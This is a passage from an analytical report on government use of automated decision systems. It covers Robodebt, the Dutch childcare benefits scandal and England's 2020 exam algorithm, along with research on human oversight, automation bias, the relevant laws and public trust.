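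The scheme was an example of the problem of many hands. One department ran it, another was responsible for the law, and the tax office supplied the data. The tax office told the commission that it had taken no specific steps to make sure every use of the data was lawful. The Ombudsman relied on what the departments told him, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal.

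### Compensation and consequences

In 2020 the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start, so no minister had to answer questions in court. The settlement paid recipients about A$112 million in 2022.

The royal commission then made officials and ministers testify, which led to more compensation. According to SBS, the first settlement did not account for information revealed at the commission. The claimants' lawyers appealed, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says this is on top of the refunds and the earlier payments. Legal and administrative costs bring the new settlement to as much as A$548.5 million.

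About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, according to The New Daily (2026), so the average payment would be about A$3,800. People who choose a fixed sum should receive it by March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than a decade after some of the debts were raised. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. Most of that seems to be refunds and cancellations of debts the government had no right to collect.

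Consequences for individuals have been much smaller. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. An official inspector found that the anti-corruption commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former judge then reconsidered the decision. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

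The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because some of their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal court. The Point (2026) reports that both had already retired. By Bovens's definition, the two had to account for their conduct, since a forum questioned them and publicly condemned it. But this took until March 2026, about 11 years after the cabinet committee approved the scheme, and taxpayers paid nearly all the financial cost.

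### Whether a human final decision is enough

Many people concluded from Robodebt that an official should always make the final decision. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said the royal commission's key message was "There should have been a human in the loop." When critics compared Robodebt to automated assessments for disability support, Bill Shorten, a government minister, replied that those assessments kept a human in the loop and that staff could change people's plans, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

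Human oversight means review by a person with the authority, time and information to change what a system proposes. It can prevent harm only if the reviewer is also able to detect errors and disagrees with the system when it is wrong.

A caseworker who received 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks. If 10 of the 200 were wrong and a proper check took 12 minutes, the caseworker could check 40 of them, and a random 40 would include two of the errors on average. Checking all 200 would take 40 hours, a full day's work for five caseworkers.

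The agency could use the time better by concentrating on recommendations that would harm someone. If 30 of the 200 would stop a payment, checking those properly would take six hours and leave about 42 seconds for each of the others. That seems sensible, but some people would then receive too little because of an error in a case that looked harmless.

Having time to review a recommendation doesn't help much if the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. The American child protection workers who did well with a risk score knew about the latest allegation, which wasn't in the model's data. A caseworker who sees only the score and the data behind it can do little more than repeat the calculation.

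Caseworkers may also have permission to disagree with a system but little practical chance to do so. If a caseworker with a daily target must spend ten minutes justifying each override in writing, long enough to handle four other cases, they will soon learn to agree. In Robodebt, officers apparently had the evidence but were not allowed to use it. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that discomfort with uncertainty may help explain why so many officials saw the flaws but did not challenge the results. Pressure from managers and ministers seems at least as likely an explanation, given how they treated those who complained.

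### What reviewers do in practice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), using three Dutch experiments about whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert, though they may have deferred too much to both.

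In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. Selective adherence is a problem for human oversight because a reviewer might correct the model's errors about some groups but not others.

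*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports a European Commission experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. They were doing the kind of review that many laws rely on, though they were not government caseworkers.

The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before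 using the system.

Green's criticism of policies that merely require a human somewhere in the process is persuasive, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. The child protection trial is a good counterexample. The bail judges, who mostly made worse decisions when they overrode their algorithm, show that frequent disagreement doesn't prove good review. An agency can test its reviewers by adding invented cases with known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch. If the imaginary caseworker catches three out of 20, the agency shouldn't tell claimants that a human has checked their case.

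Even an excellent reviewer wouldn't make the agency accountable. A caseworker who corrects nine of the day's ten errors has helped nine people, but nobody has asked the agency why its model makes those errors. The caseworker may also be an easy person to blame for the tenth, despite having little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

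### What the law requires

Several governments have passed laws or issued rules about automated and AI-assisted decisions. Four of the most important are the EU's data protection law (GDPR), the EU's AI Act, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the 2025 White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI.

| | GDPR | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Canada's directive | US memorandum, high-impact uses |
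|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people about fully automated decisions with serious effects | Tell people that the system is helping to decide their case | Give notice in plain language, depending on the level of risk | Not among the minimum safeguards |
| Impact assessment | Required if the risk to people is high | Public bodies must assess effects on fundamental rights | Required and published | Required |
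| Reasons | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Explain the decision, in more detail at higher risk | Not among the minimum safeguards |
| Appeal | Human review and a chance to contest, or safeguards in national law | Complaint to a regulator, besides ordinary appeals | Tell people how they can challenge the decision | Human review and appeal where appropriate |
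| Enforcement | Regulators and courts, with compensation for harm | Regulators, once the duties apply | Internal government measures | Agencies must stop non-compliant uses, but can grant waivers |

These rules apply in addition to ordinary administrative law. For example, the Constitution or a particular statute often requires American agencies to give reasons and a hearing, even though the memorandum doesn't require either. Both EU laws let each country decide whether its regulator can fine public bodies.

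The GDPR mainly restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an agency might try to avoid the restriction by having an official approve whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 by ruling that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it when choosing whom to lend to. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation.

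The AI Act goes further on human oversight. It requires reviewers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, and it calls for systems designed to keep reviewers aware of automation bias. It doesn't set a minimum time for each case, so a review of 2.4 minutes might still comply. The Act classes AI that decides eligibility for benefits as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on 2 December 2027. The Act's bans on a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

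Robodebt is a useful test of these rules because it was so simple. The AI Act and the American memorandum cover only AI, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so probably neither would have applied. The GDPR would have covered debts that took effect without human review, whatever the technology. Canada's directive would also have covered the scheme, because it includes simple rule-based software and systems that only assist an official. But the directive is the government's instruction to itself, and a department willing to ignore its own lawyers might ignore the directive too.

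Australia has been slow to write such rules. The royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. The framework would include a clear route to review, notices in plain language and algorithms open to independent experts. UTS (2023), a Sydney university, reported that the government had accepted these proposals. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained in April that nothing had changed. It said that people who challenge some automated assessments can still only get an order for the system to reassess them, which does little to help if the system is at fault.

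According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out other royal commission recommendations, on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney argues that the wider reforms better protect individual rights and show some untested promise against system-wide harm, but do little about the deeper causes. Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice.

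The tribunal cases support Carney's distinction between individual rights and system-wide harm. People who appealed could get their own debts cancelled, while those who didn't know how to appeal went on paying. The royal commission recommended publishing first-level decisions that raise important points of law, so that other claimants and their lawyers could use them. Under a stronger rule, an agency that lost a case because of its method would have a fixed time to appeal or stop using the method altogether.

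## What a public failure does to trust

Anyone who received a false debt notice from Robodebt had good reason to trust the agency less, but how far such distrust spreads is harder to know. A failure can lower trust in the system that failed, in unrelated AI systems, or in government as a whole. If people distrust only one fraud model, the agency can replace it. If they suspect every model, a careful city may struggle to win support for a good one. If they stop believing officials in general, better software won't help much.

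The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims of its childcare benefits scandal, according to a finance ministry progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). They make up about 0.3% of the country's adults, so a national survey of 2,000 people would include about six of them. Even if the share of victims who trust the government fell from 60% to zero, the national figure would drop by less than 0.2 percentage points.

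People who only read about a failure know what journalists tell them, and many others never read about it. If a story lowers trust by 10 points among readers but only three in ten people read it, average trust falls by 3 points. Most experiments measure the effect of reading about a failure rather than experiencing one, because researchers can give anyone an article but can't ethically take away their benefits.

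### From one algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people, mostly paid online respondents. Typically, some participants read about a mistake an algorithm had made in a public service, and others read about the same mistake made by a person. One text, based on a real news story, described how Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for a different state was to get such decisions wrong.

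| Expected failure elsewhere, from 1 to 7 | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, national sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud checks, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |
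| Monitoring of child abuse | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

People generalised more from an algorithm's failure in every case. Ignorance of computers probably doesn't explain this, since technology workers showed much the same gap as the national sample. In the unemployment experiment, participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference either.

Longoni and colleagues think the reason is that people see AI systems as a uniform group. People know from experience how much humans differ, but algorithms look alike from the outside. In the unemployment experiment, participants saw more similarity among algorithms than among officials (5.60 against 4.46), and this perception statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures.

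A further experiment tested the explanation by telling some participants that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have little in common. This lowered the expected failure of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer clearly different from the 4.45 for a person. If participants had simply disliked algorithms, the gap should have remained.

The gap also disappeared when the second state's algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. But people may just expect fewer mistakes when someone checks the results, whether or not they have read about a failure. They may also be wrong to feel reassured, because reviewers often miss a system's errors. In another experiment, the gap was clear only among people who were fairly uncomfortable with new technology.

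These beliefs could affect what people do. Parents who read that an algorithm had miscalculated family benefits said they would be less likely to apply for such benefits in their own state than parents who read that a person had. In the child abuse experiment, participants' trust in a police department in another state averaged 2.52 out of 7 if that department used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person.

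That difference of 1.5 points is between an algorithm's failure and a person's, not between a failure and no failure, so it doesn't measure the damage the failure did. People might dislike the idea of police using an algorithm to monitor child abuse even if no algorithm had ever gone wrong. A single official is also an odd comparison, because no state has one person calculate everyone's benefits. One experiment partly addressed this by including a failure by a brand. People generalised from it about as much as from a person's failure, and less than from an algorithm's.

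Generalising from one failure is sometimes reasonable. If two states buy their software from the same supplier, an error in one state's system is evidence about the other's. Longoni and colleagues think systems are unlikely to be this similar in practice, but residents usually cannot check.

### What later experiments add

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four more experiments in which people generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human ones. It offers a different explanation, that people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Both explanations could be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. If people think all systems are the same, a city should explain how its own system differs from the one that failed. If they think AI can't learn, the agency that failed should show that it has corrected the fault.

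*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included a no-failure comparison. Participants read about a human or AI office assistant that either deliberately installed malicious software or installed ordinary software. In the first study, with about 720 people, the misconduct damaged the moral reputation of chatbot assistants and human assistants by similar amounts. The second study, with 684 people, covered all AIs and all humans, and only the AIs' reputation suffered. That comparison is rather uneven because people already know many other humans. The misconduct was also deliberate, unlike a benefits model's miscalculation.

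Good impressions of an AI system, like bad ones, can carry over from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Someone who finished one task believing the AI was 20 points less accurate typically started the next task expecting its accuracy to be 6 to 8 points lower. Participants also changed their minds at only about half the rate the evidence warranted, so people may take a long time to notice when a system improves.

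However, a bad experience with one algorithm doesn't always reduce trust in others. The American online workers whom an algorithm turned down for a better job did not become detectably less supportive of government AI. Distrust probably spreads most easily between systems that people think do the same kind of work.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid working parents an advance towards the cost of registered childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. For years, officials treated the benefit as all or nothing, so parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share could lose it for the whole year.

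Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers €10,000. The parents have receipts for €1,500 of their €2,000 share. Officials could demand the entire €10,000 back because of the missing €500, and after three years of this the family would owe €30,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

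From 2013, the tax authority also used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. According to Amnesty International, the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

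Officials also discriminated without using the model. When they suspected some applicants of Ghanaian nationality of fraud, they asked for a list of every applicant with that nationality. They stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, including about 300 families in one case. They also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which kept them from getting an affordable repayment plan.

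Many families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which criticised officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021.

### Harm from the model, the law and officials

The model influenced whom officials checked, but their reading of the law determined how much a family lost. Even with a perfectly fair model, officials would still have demanded €10,000 over a missing €500. Under a milder rule, the biased model would still have harmed foreign parents by subjecting them to more checks, but the mistakes those checks found would rarely have ruined anyone.

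The criteria for recognising victims also show how much depended on officials. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists five signs that officials were biased against a parent. They had stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case, asked for too many documents, run a zero-tolerance investigation, failed to ask for missing information, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Such bias is only one ground for compensation, but because officials could do all of this without a model, the 43,753 recognised victims are not a count of people harmed by AI. Replacing the model alone would have left most of the danger in place.

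### Compensation in 2026

Nearly 70,000 parents had applied for compensation by the end of 2025. A recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. The formula includes €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. Eerste Kamer (2026), a set of official answers to questions from the Dutch senate, puts total payments under this part of the scheme at over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025.

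Parents whose losses were greater can claim more, and over 20,000 had done so by June 2026. The government wants to compensate them all by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland reported in September that a foundation handling many of these claims settled about 300 a month and needed to settle at least 675 (*Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). Children may have claims too. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of questions to the government, cites a November ruling that the state is liable for harm to one victim's children.

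The repair effort has itself created distrust. The government had promised to review the files of all victims' children taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes the families' anger when they learned that the reviews would not happen for now.

There is also a dispute over whether some parents recognised as victims really were. In June the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge, called this account incorrect and incomplete. She said the surviving records show that officials sent letters but not whether or how parents replied, and she refused to reopen the cases.

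Deciding how much proof to require for compensation is like setting the threshold of a fraud model. Strict requirements would deny money to genuine victims who lost their papers years ago, much as the original scheme did. If the rules are generous, the state will also pay some people it didn't wrong, and other taxpayers may resent that.

### Whether trust fell

Overlapping events make it impossible to isolate the scandal's effect on trust in the Dutch government. Trust rose sharply early in the pandemic and fell in 2021, when the public was also reacting to lockdowns and a curfew. That spring, Rutte faced a censure motion over coalition talks about the future of Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who had helped expose the scandal. Comparing a survey from before 2020 with one from after 2021 would measure the combined effect of all these events.

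Rutte's party won the most seats in the March 2021 election, two months after his government resigned, and gained one seat. But people vote for many reasons, and some may have wanted an experienced prime minister during a pandemic even if they trusted him less.

In the benefits office's survey of its own users, reported in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen, 46% were satisfied that they knew where they stood with the office and 17% were dissatisfied. Without a comparable figure from before the scandal, we can't tell whether satisfaction has recovered. Most users were also never victims, and knowing where one stands is only part of trust.

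International evidence doesn't settle whether public failures reduce trust in government AI. The OECD identified public resistance as a possible obstacle in almost half of the government AI projects it reviewed, and says that past failures are sometimes part of the reason. But countries that have had a national scandal aren't always unusually distrustful of government AI. The United Kingdom is among the most sceptical countries, while Australia, where the Robodebt scandal took place, is not.

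A panel survey already under way when a scandal broke would provide better evidence if it asked the same people about the failed system, other AI and the government. Researchers could also compare victims over time with similar claimants whom the agency had treated properly.

### England's exam grades

In 2020 England cancelled its school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a statistical model to stop grades from rising too much. For most classes, the model predicted a spread of grades from the school's results in previous years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. Ofqual then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. A brilliant pupil at a school with no history of top grades could therefore be denied a top grade. Very small classes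 kept their teachers' estimates, which helped private schools because they had more such classes.

The A-level results, which decide most university places, came out on 13 August. Nearly 40% of grades were lower than teachers had estimated. Pupils protested in the streets, and four days later the government gave every pupil the teacher's estimate if it was higher.

English pupils all got their results on the same morning and had an obvious alternative in their teachers' grades, while Dutch parents received separate letters over many years, and many had no idea that others were in the same position. Replacing a grade was also much easier than repaying a family that had lost its home, although some pupils had already lost a university place. The sophistication of the models had little to do with the contrast between the two cases.

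A quick withdrawal limits the harm, but it doesn't show that trust recovered. The model and its withdrawal came within a week of each other, so surveys taken months apart can't separate their effects, and the U-turn may also have reduced trust. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, then blamed a "mutant algorithm", though ministers had asked for grades to stay close to those of earlier years. If pupils blamed algorithms rather than that aim, they might distrust other public algorithms too, as the experiments by Longoni and colleagues suggest.

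### Repairing trust

After such failures, governments have tried apologies, compensation, withdrawal, inquiries and new rules, but mostly without a comparison group to show whether these raised trust. Telling people that AI systems differ, or that a person makes the final decision, is a more modest measure, but in experiments it lowered their expectation that a second system would fail. These experiments didn't test whether people regained trust in the agency responsible for the first failure.

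In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues tested how apologies and denials affect trust between individuals. They showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored trust better than a denial when the accountant was accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. An apology also worked better if evidence of guilt emerged later, as it often does when a parliament investigates. An agency that denies a real failure therefore takes a considerable risk, besides misleading the public.

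In the Dutch scheme, a personal case handler apologises to each victim on the government's behalf and explains what happened year by year. Parents rate this contact well, which is encouraging, but they may like a kind case handler and still distrust the ministry. Compensation's effect on trust is also hard to judge, because victims receive it together with an apology, and often after a long wait that itself causes resentment.

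An inquiry can establish what happened, but it can also lower trust by revealing previously unknown misconduct. Trust in the Australian civil service rose by 10 points in the two years after the Robodebt commission reported, although much else changed in that time. New rules may do more to prevent the next failure than to win back people harmed by the last one. According to a government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch benefits office has been sending some claimants redesigned letters since June 2026 that show in detail how it calculated their benefit. A parent can use such a letter to find a mistake before it becomes a debt, which makes the office more trustworthy even if trust measured in surveys doesn't rise.

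The office is introducing the letters in stages, so it could test them fairly easily. It could choose at random which claimants get the new letter first, then compare how many errors each group catches and how much each group trusts the office.
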